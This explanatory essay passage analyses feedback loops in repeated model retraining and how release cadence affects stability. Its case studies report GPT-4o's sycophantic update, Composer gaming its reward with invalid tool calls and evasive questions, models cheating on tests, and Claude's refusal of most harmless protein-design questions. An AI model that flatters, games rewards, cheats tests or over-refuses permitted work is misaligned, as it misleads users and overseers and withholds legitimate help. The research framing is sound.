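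A negative b could come from overcorrection. Suppose the tone would otherwise stay the same, and the developer responds to complaints by cutting warmth by c points for every point of excess. If the current excess is x, the next version's excess is (1 − c)x, so b = 1 − c. Setting c = 1 removes the excess exactly, and c = 1.5 gives b = −0.5. With c = 2.5, b = −1.5, so each correction produces a larger error in the opposite direction.

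Real quantities have limits. For example, a chatbot can flatter users in at most 100 percent of its answers. If warmth can only range from −5 to 5, the runaway loop reaches 5 in the fourth round and stays there, and the widening swings become a permanent cycle between −5 and 5. A loop that has reached its upper limit looks stable, so someone who began observing it in round five would see no sign that it had run away.

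If a system has one adjustable number and a continuous response with the same sign over the whole range, it can only oscillate, run away or settle somewhere in between. If the response is positive, the values move steadily in one direction until they reach a fixed point or a limit. If it is negative, every second value moves this way, so the longest possible cycle has two values. More complicated behaviour requires either more than one adjustable number or a response that changes sign.

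### Chaos with several learners

In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study several learners whose predictions jointly change the data they all train on, as when hedge funds predict prices and then move them by trading. In their model, the outcome moves against the predictions, and the collective influence L is the sum of the learners' separate effects on the outcome. In each round, every learner takes one gradient step of fixed size η.

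In their simulated example, a model has two weights that add up to 1, so a single number p describes it, and the stable value is p = 0.7. If all learners start with the same model, each round multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by

exp[−20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7)]

This is the linear loop with b = 1 − 4.2η(1 + L) close to 0.7. If η is 0.05 and each learner has an influence of 1, b is 0.58 with one learner, −0.89 with eight and −1.1 with nine, so adding a ninth learner makes the stable point unstable. With fourteen learners, b is −2.15, and a model that starts at 0.2 moves successively to 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96 and 0.34.

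Piliouras and Yu prove that for any fixed step size, a large enough L makes such a system chaotic. They call a system chaotic if it has infinitely many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. The result also holds for a single learner with enough influence. In their simulations, the chaos persisted when the learners estimated gradients from small, noisy samples.

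They also prove that for any given influence, small enough steps lead to the stable point, under some technical conditions. Full retraining can fail to reach that point, as in the traffic example. Here it gives p′ = 0.7 − L(p − 0.7), cut off at 0 and 1, which cycles when L exceeds 1.

Companies that train chatbots on the same web text also share data, but the result may not apply to them because that text probably pulls each model towards the others' output instead of pushing back. The result also does not contradict Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for several developers. That guarantee requires no-regret learners, and a step size that never shrinks does not ensure that average regret goes to zero.

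### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented failure of a chatbot release began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

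A small change in reward weights can have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a plain one on the main reward and 0.6 higher on predicted thumbs-up. If predicted thumbs-up counts for 20 percent of the total reward, the flattering answer scores 0.04 lower overall. At 30 percent it scores 0.04 higher, and training with a light KL penalty could then switch most answers to flattery in a single update.

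Results from OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. No test measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it based on the trial. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with employees, that the version, known internally as HH, also made people more likely to return to ChatGPT each day.

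The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, because it flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Staff changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

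The episode was one bad update. HH was in general use for only a few days, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its ratings were used to train a successor. A change in reward weights is enough to explain the jump, even if users' tastes did not change.

The sycophancy may have been part of a longer trend. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version OpenAI went back to, a March release called GG, was also sycophantic, and chief executive Sam Altman said the last couple of updates had been too flattering. A self-fulfilling loop would produce two steps in the same direction, but so would giving users' approval more weight in each update. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI would have to show whether people rated the same answers differently after using GG.

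### Composer's missing penalties

Cursor trains Composer, its coding agent, on users' live reactions and deploys each new checkpoint within hours, so a fault in the reward can quickly carry over from one version to the next. Jackson and colleagues describe two such faults.

Composer calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. During training, Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

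The other fault was in the part of the reward that depended on Composer's code edits. Composer could avoid the penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Suppose the reward is 1 for a good edit, −1 for a bad one and 0 for a question. An edit with probability p of being good then has an average reward of 2p − 1, so asking has a higher average reward whenever p is below one half. Some questions are useful, but the incentive to ask never reversed under Cursor's reward, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Staff noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilized the share.

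Both are cases of reward exploitation, and both would have happened even if users had never changed their behaviour. The falling edit rate still has the form of a runaway across releases, because each checkpoint produced the data for the next and the rate kept falling until someone intervened. The pattern resembles that of the chatbot trained on its own filtered answers, where a constant push in one direction moves the model towards a limit.

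Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live training, because real users are trying to get things done and will not accept a cheat. That holds only for behaviour that the reward counts. Here the reward omitted failures, so users' annoyance could not correct the flaw. The same method did improve the product in a trial of Composer 1.5, where edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

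### A habit passed from model to model

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that comes closer to a true loop across releases, in which the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and staff and users noticed an even bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

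The source was a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. During training, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy prompt as in those written with it.

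Text written by the models then went back into training. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It describes a feedback loop in which rewarded answers contain the habit, become training examples and make the next model more prone to it. The company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Staff added an instruction to suppress the mentions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

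This loop ran through the models' own text and a faulty reward, so it provides little evidence about whether users' tastes follow a chatbot. Even here, b is unknown, because the reward pushed in the same direction during training and OpenAI does not say how much of the increase came from the reward and how much from recycled text. Removing both at once was sensible, but it left no way to tell their effects apart from the results of the fix. If OpenAI had removed only the reward, a further rise in the next model would have pointed to the recycled text.

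### Corrections by staff

Staff ended every one of these episodes by changing the reward, the data, the prompt or the deployed version. Their reactions are part of the dynamics. Suppose that retraining alone would multiply the excess x by b, and staff then remove c points for every point of excess they saw in the last version. The combined rule is

x′ = (b − c)x

With b = 1.5, the loop would run away without correction, but it settles if c is between 0.5 and 2.5. At c = 1 the combined coefficient, b − c, is 0.5 and the loop settles, while at c = 3 it is −1.5 and the correction causes ever wider swings. In either case, the released versions show only the difference b − c.

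ChatGPT's tone after April 2025 is an example of such corrections. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which became the default in August, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October, Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and customers can now choose among several personalities. That month, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

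The tone therefore changed direction twice in six months, as it would with a negative coefficient. Nobody has published measurements of all these versions on one scale, so we cannot tell whether the swings are shrinking. Some of the causes, such as lawsuits, safety research and growth targets, also fall outside the theory's distribution map, which covers only the data that a model produces.

### One behaviour over many releases

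Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 102 models from 17 companies 60 standard requests for advice, in each of which the user stated a leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But the share of supporting arguments has shown no significant trend since 2024 (an estimated change of −0.24 percentage points a year), whereas a feedback loop amplifying flattery across the industry should have raised it steadily.

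Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with 1,500 people suggests a possible limit on sycophancy. Participants found a chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable when it was prompted to be more sycophantic. This seems to conflict with the GPT-4o trial, in which users liked the flattering version. However, the prompted chatbot was more sycophantic than any of the 102 models, so approval may rise with flattery up to a point and then fall. Lower ratings would then discourage flattery beyond that point, keeping it well below its maximum. The flat trend could equally reflect corrections by staff, and an average over many companies can stay flat despite opposite movements within them.

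Answers may have grown longer, but the evidence is weak. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested 76 models on 304 prompts that need only a very short answer, and counted the extra characters in each response. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the least wordy, with a typical excess of 23 characters, compared with 87 for GPT-5.2. Across the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and excess length was only 0.21, so date accounts for about 4 percent of the variation. A correlation at least that strong would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

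Refusal rates have changed in jumps and in different directions from one model release to the next. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on the same protein-design questions. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused 32.9 and 33.3 percent of the harmless ones, while Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 percent. The recorded reason for almost all refusals by Anthropic's models was a safety policy, so the jump may come from a filter around the model rather than from retraining. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight releases on a different set of prompts. Newer GPT and Claude models refused less than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more.

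A single trend line can also hide a reversal. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how often 44 model versions cheated in tests. Overall, the odds of cheating fell by 71 percent per year of release date. But among the 28 versions released before July 2026, the odds nearly tripled each year, and the whole decline came from a sharp drop in later versions. The paper cautions that capability, design, training and developers' decisions all changed along with release date, so the cause of the drop cannot be determined from the trend alone.

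All these tests use fixed questions and leave out the users' side of the loop. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public chat logs to measure users' reactions, comparing nearly identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. A refusal by the March 2023 version of GPT-4 made users 17.4 percentage points less likely to send another message. The drop was 13.4 points for the November 2023 version and 9.8 points for the January 2024 version.

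Each figure is roughly three-quarters of the one before, which is consistent with a loop settling with b at about 0.75, but three points fit many other rules too, and the users may have changed. Kireyev found that the penalty for a refusal by the same version of GPT-4o was 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic and 2.9 in a sample of riskier prompts, so a different mix of users could by itself produce a fall of that size.

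A developer could measure b more directly by keeping a second line of releases that staff don't correct manually. The developer would serve it to a small random group of consenting users and retrain it only on their data. Comparing it with the main line over several rounds would show how much of the apparent stability comes from staff corrections. Safety rules would still have to apply, so the experiment would suit tone or answer length better than refusals.

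## What release cadence can and cannot control

Developers choose the release cadence, which ranges from Cursor's five hours to several months. They can't directly set the feedback coefficient b, because it depends partly on how users react. Whether cadence affects stability depends on how quickly the data respond to a new version.

### Data that respond at once

In the basic theory, the data distribution depends only on the current model. Retraining therefore produces the same sequence of models at any cadence, and only the dates differ. If the sequence diverges, a slower cadence only delays the divergence.

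A chatbot's own answers, which are part of its log, change as soon as the developer releases a new model. In the earlier example of a filter that favours answer A, each round of retraining multiplied the odds of A by 1.5, however long the round lasted. Over ten weeks, A's share therefore rises from 50 to 98 percent if the developer releases weekly, but only to 60 percent if the developer releases every ten weeks.

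Users' habits probably change more slowly, so a new version may arrive before people have finished adapting to the old one.

### Users who adapt gradually

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, give the population a memory. The new data distribution d depends on the deployed model and on the previous distribution:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ)

Here ε limits how much the new distribution can move per unit of change in either the model or the previous distribution. If ε is below 1 and the developer keeps one model in service, the data settle on a distribution that depends only on that model. Retraining after every round converges if

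ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

When β = γ, this requires ε to be below 1/2, while the theory without memory allows any ε below 1. An example in the paper shows that the stricter limit is necessary. The loss is (y − θ)², and each outcome is 1 + ε × (last outcome) + ε × (deployed forecast). The developer deploys the last outcome as the next forecast, so each round multiplies the change between successive forecasts by 2ε. At ε = 0.6 this factor is 1.2, so the forecasts diverge.

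Brown and colleagues also analyse delayed retraining, in which the developer keeps each model in service until the data have almost stopped moving. In the example, the outcome under a fixed forecast θ settles at (1 + εθ)/(1 − ε), so each retraining multiplies changes by ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.4 this factor is 0.67, compared with 0.8 for retraining every round. At ε = 0.6 it is 1.5, compared with 1.2. Waiting doesn't stabilise the loop in the second case because the full effect of a change in the model on the outcome is larger than the change itself.

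When retraining converges, waiting longer between retrainings can reduce the number needed, but convergence takes longer. Brown and colleagues simulated a bank with three groups of applicants. One group responds to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. They prove that for this kind of delay the classical condition, ρ below 1, is enough for convergence with any number of groups. They compared retraining every round with retraining every third round, at three strengths of response. Retraining every third round needed fewer retrainings at the two weaker strengths, but retraining every round took less time at all three.

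At those two strengths, both schedules also reached high accuracy long before the model stopped changing. The schedule made little difference to fairness between the groups. Over the first ten rounds, the quickest group received 2.37 percent more favourable predictions than the slowest when the bank retrained every round, and 2.09 percent more when it waited.

### How the sign of the feedback matters

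The following illustration uses another kind of response from the same paper, in which the data move a fixed fraction of the way to the full response. Let x be the deployed model's distance from the fixed point. The developer has just fitted the model to the latest data, so the data are also at x. The full response would take them to bx. If users move only a fraction q of the way before the next release, the next model's distance is

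x′ = x + q(bx − x) = [1 + q(b − 1)] x

Suppose users cover 40 percent of the remaining distance each week.

| Time between releases | q | Factor per release, b = −1.5 | Factor per release, b = 1.5 | Growth per week, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 27% |
| 1 week | 0.40 | 0 | 1.20 | 20% |
| 2 weeks | 0.64 | −0.60 | 1.32 | 15% |
| 4 weeks | 0.87 | −1.18 | 1.44 | 9% |
| 9 weeks | 0.99 | −1.47 | 1.49 | 5% |

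With b = −1.5, a developer who waits for the full response multiplies the error by −1.5 at each release, so the swings keep growing. Weekly releases remove the error because the developer refits just when users have moved far enough to cancel it. The loop settles for any wait shorter than about 22 days, so cadence alone can determine whether this kind of feedback is stable.

With b = 1.5, the factor is above 1 at every cadence, so the loop never settles. This could happen if users' tastes drift strongly enough towards what the chatbot gives them. Releasing every nine weeks instead of weekly still slows the growth, which gives staff more time to notice the problem. After nine weeks, an error of 1 has grown to 5.2 with weekly releases and to 1.5 with a single release.

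If b is between 0 and 1, the loop settles at any cadence. With b = 0.5, weekly releases bring the error below 5 percent in 14 weeks. Releasing every nine weeks requires only five releases but takes 45 weeks.

With weekly releases at b = −1.5, the error disappears in one release, but Brown and colleagues' condition does not capture this benefit. The next data are 0.6 times the old data minus 0.6 times the deployed model, so ε is 0.6. With squared loss, ε(1 + β/γ) is 1.2, which is above the limit of 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The effects of the old data and the deployed model cancel here because their signs are opposite, but the theorem uses only their sizes.

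### Reactions that reach the data late

The cancellation depends on timing. Suppose users' reactions to a version reach the training data m releases late, perhaps because raters have a backlog. The rule for weekly releases at b = −1.5 becomes

x(t+1) = 0.6x(t) − 0.6x(t − m)

| Lag m, in releases | Long-run factor for the size of the swings, per release |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.94 |
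| 3 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.01 |

The loop settles if the lag is three releases or fewer, though at a lag of three the swings take about 70 releases to halve. At a lag of four or more, the swings keep growing. A full swing at a lag of four takes about 12 releases, so someone who watched only four or five releases might mistake the oscillation for a steady trend.

Releasing less often doesn't solve this problem. If the ratings are always delayed by four weeks, a developer who releases every two weeks is only two releases behind, but users also adapt further between releases. The swings widen by about 1 percent a week with weekly releases, 2 percent with releases every two weeks, and 3 percent with releases every four weeks. To stop the swings, the developer would have to get the ratings sooner or change the model less each time.

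### Smaller steps at the same cadence

Developers can set the size of each change independently of the cadence. Suppose users respond fully before every release, but the developer moves the model only a fraction s of the way to its new best fit. The factor is then 1 + s(b − 1), the earlier formula with s in place of q. At b = −1.5, a developer who waits months for the full response can still remove the error in one release by choosing s = 0.4.

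Smaller steps also make late data less harmful. With s = 0.2 and b = −1.5, the rule with a lag of m releases is x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) − 0.3x(t − m). It settles for lags of up to eight releases, compared with three at s = 0.4.

At b = 1.5 neither smaller steps nor a different cadence gives convergence, but two other controls do. This comparison assumes that users respond fully before each release:

| Method | Factor at b = −1.5 | Factor at b = 1.5 |
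|---|---|---|
| Full refit | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Step of 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Hardt's penalty with δ = 1 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| Half the data from a fixed outside source | −0.75 | 0.75 |

Unlike step size and cadence, the penalty and the outside data also change the fixed point where the loop settles. So if a chatbot is converging to a bad fixed point, changing the release schedule won't make it converge to a better one.

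Small steps have a further advantage when data are noisy. In Hardt's result for developers who learn from one example per release, the expected squared error never falls to zero if the step size is constant. For small steps, the remaining error is roughly proportional to the step size, so halving the step roughly halves the error, but the model then needs about twice as many releases to cover the same distance. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) combines small steps with a population that adapts gradually, and finds that the model still converges to the stable point, but more slowly.

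For a chatbot, the nearest equivalents of step size are the learning rate, the number of training steps and a KL penalty for diverging from the previous release. None of them corresponds exactly to the fraction s, because a network's answers do not change in proportion to its training.

### How much to learn between releases

A developer can also update a model many times before releasing it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare *greedy deployment*, in which the developer releases the model after every update, with *lazy deployment*, in which the developer makes many updates on data collected under the current release before the next one. In their setting the population responds fully to each release, so lazy deployment gives the developer more data without giving users extra time to adapt.

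Ignoring constants, greedy deployment needs on the order of 10,000 examples and 10,000 releases to reach an expected squared error of 1/10,000. Under lazy deployment, the number of examples collected before each release grows as a power of the number of releases so far. Reaching the same error takes on the order of 100 releases and a million examples if that power is 2, and about 10 releases and 100,000 examples if it is 4.

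However, the constants can matter more than these rates. Even with unlimited data, lazy deployment is not guaranteed to converge faster than full retraining, where each release may only reduce the squared error to ρ² times its previous value. At ρ = 0.9, 12 percent of the initial squared error could remain after ten releases.

In simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, greedy deployment did better when feedback was weak, and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. Feedback reduces the effective curvature for greedy deployment from γ to γ − εβ, so progress slows as ρ approaches 1. Under lazy deployment, updates between releases keep the full curvature γ because the data stay the same until the next release. In the simulated bank at a sensitivity of 100, far above the limit where the guarantee holds, lazy deployment clearly did better, and longer gaps between releases helped further.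 In another simulation, shorter gaps brought faster early progress, but longer gaps did better in the long run. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also note that every release burdens users, who have to adapt to it.

Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, study a setting closer to a chatbot's, in which a system learns by reinforcement and its environment adapts gradually. Brown and colleagues treat the old environment and the deployed system as having equal influence on the new environment, but Rank and colleagues separate the two influences. They note that if each round is short, probably only a small fraction of people respond within it, so the old environment has the stronger influence.

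A developer can retrain every round, every k rounds on the latest round's data, or every k rounds on a mixture of data from all k rounds, with more weight on recent rounds.

| Criterion | Every round | Every k rounds, latest data | Every k rounds, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty needed for guaranteed convergence | Higher when the system has little influence | Lower when the system has little influence | As for latest data |
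| Number of retrainings | Most | Fewer | Fewer |
| Data needed per round | Most, at an equal penalty | Less | Least, when the environment changes slowly |

The penalty in the table reduces accuracy, because a heavier penalty moves the result further from the solution the developer would choose without one. Retraining every round may still take fewer rounds in total.

Mixing works because old data are still informative when the environment changes slowly. With k = 3 and each round weighted 1.1 times as much as the previous one, the latest round supplies only 37 percent of the data. In the experiments, a program moved through a small grid while a second program could override its moves and gradually adapted to it. The mixed schedule settled fastest, even though it retrained fewer times than the every-round schedule. It also settled fastest when the second program adapted almost at once, although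 in theory old data are of little value then. Rank and colleagues suspect it did so because it used more data, which reduced noise. The experiment therefore does not show that waiting by itself helped.

For chatbot developers who keep old comparisons, the results favour weighting recent ones more heavily.

### Drift during the wait

All these schedules assume that only the model changes people's behaviour. But while a developer waits, news, competitors and changes in the user base also alter what people ask for. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data as a mixture:

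Dₜ(θ) = (1 − α)D(θ) + αPₜ

Pₜ is the part of the data that the model does not affect, and α is its share, which can also vary over time. The stable model now changes whenever Pₜ does. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − α)ρ, so outside data make the condition for convergence easier to meet. The classical theorem gives no guarantee when ρ = 1.2, but with α = 0.3 the bound is 0.84, so each retraining still reduces the distance.

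When the stable model drifts, longer gaps between releases leave the deployed model further behind it. Suppose the stable model moves steadily by one unit a week, and each retraining halves the deployed model's distance to it. The deployed model eventually trails by up to two units with weekly releases and by up to eight with releases every four weeks. Frequent retraining helps less if outside changes are unpredictable, because the latest data are then a poor guide to the next round.

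Lee and Zrnic tested this with credit data on 30,000 people, some of whom adjusted their features to the model while an outside group did not. They measured regret, here the total loss above that of the moving stable models. An outside group that changed at random every round made retraining harder, and regret was higher the longer that group kept a large share of the data. When the outside group stayed the same, it stabilized retraining. Regret was then lower the longer the group kept a large share, and lowest when all the data came from it.

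Lee and Zrnic's guarantees under drift are also better for lazy than for greedy deployment. With lazy deployment, average regret goes to zero if the stable model's movements shrink to zero at any rate. For greedy deployment, the proof requires the movements to shrink faster than 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. Lee and Zrnic do not know whether greedy deployment does worse or the proof is too weak.

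### Who adapts to whom

Cadence can also affect which equilibrium the loop reaches if users learn how the developer reacts to them. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a game between a decision-maker and people who adjust to its rules. The leader in the game chooses with the follower's response in mind. Theory usually treats the decision-maker as the leader, but a decision-maker that updates faster than people adapt becomes the follower, because it responds to whatever they do. The decision-maker can reach the equilibrium for either order of play by choosing how often to update, and in some standard settings both sides prefer the one in which people lead.

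A single chatbot user has little reason to rate responses strategically, since one rating among millions barely changes the next version. An organized group of users might have more reason to, and so might a large business customer whose model is trained on its own staff's reactions.

It is also unclear whether users or models usually adapt faster. *Stay or Stray* (2026), a study of recommender systems, assumes that users as a group change more slowly than the system's parameters. It warns that otherwise users might change before the system could learn their preferences. The assumption is plausible for Cursor's five-hour cycle. But when releases are months apart, users who settle on their habits within a few conversations would finish adapting long before the next version.

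### Fast and slow loops in practice

Jackson and colleagues argue for fast loops because these keep the training data current. Training on answers from an older version is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Frequent releases also let a developer make smaller changes, so there is less to undo if one goes wrong. But even current data are noisy, and Jackson and colleagues need large batches to see any progress. A product with few users may take weeks to collect as much data as Cursor gets in hours.

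Slow loops leave time for slow checks. Cursor runs automated tests on every version before release, but a five-hour cycle is too short for a week of expert testing or a trial that follows users for a month. Some harms also take time to appear. If advice turns out badly after four weeks, a developer who releases every five hours may have released more than 130 newer versions by then. A complaint would be hard to trace to a particular change, and the fault might already have spread through later training data.

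Extra time before a release helps only if someone uses it to look for the right problem. OpenAI's checks before the GPT-4o update, for example, did not measure sycophancy.

Frequent small releases can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose a test can only detect accuracy drops of at least 2 points, and each release is half a point less accurate than the one before. Every release passes, but after 20 of them the chatbot is 10 points worse. A developer can catch this by comparing each version with both its predecessor and a fixed older version.

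The best cadence may change as chatbots take on longer tasks. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before a user returns, which will make feedback less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result. If Cursor kept its five-hour cycle, more of the feedback would be about versions of Composer it had already replaced, as in the example with late reactions.

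A developer can release different kinds of updates at different cadences. Routine updates under an unchanged reward could go out quickly, while changes to the reward, like the one in the GPT-4o update, could wait for longer trials and human review. Composer's falling edit rate is a reason to monitor routine updates too.
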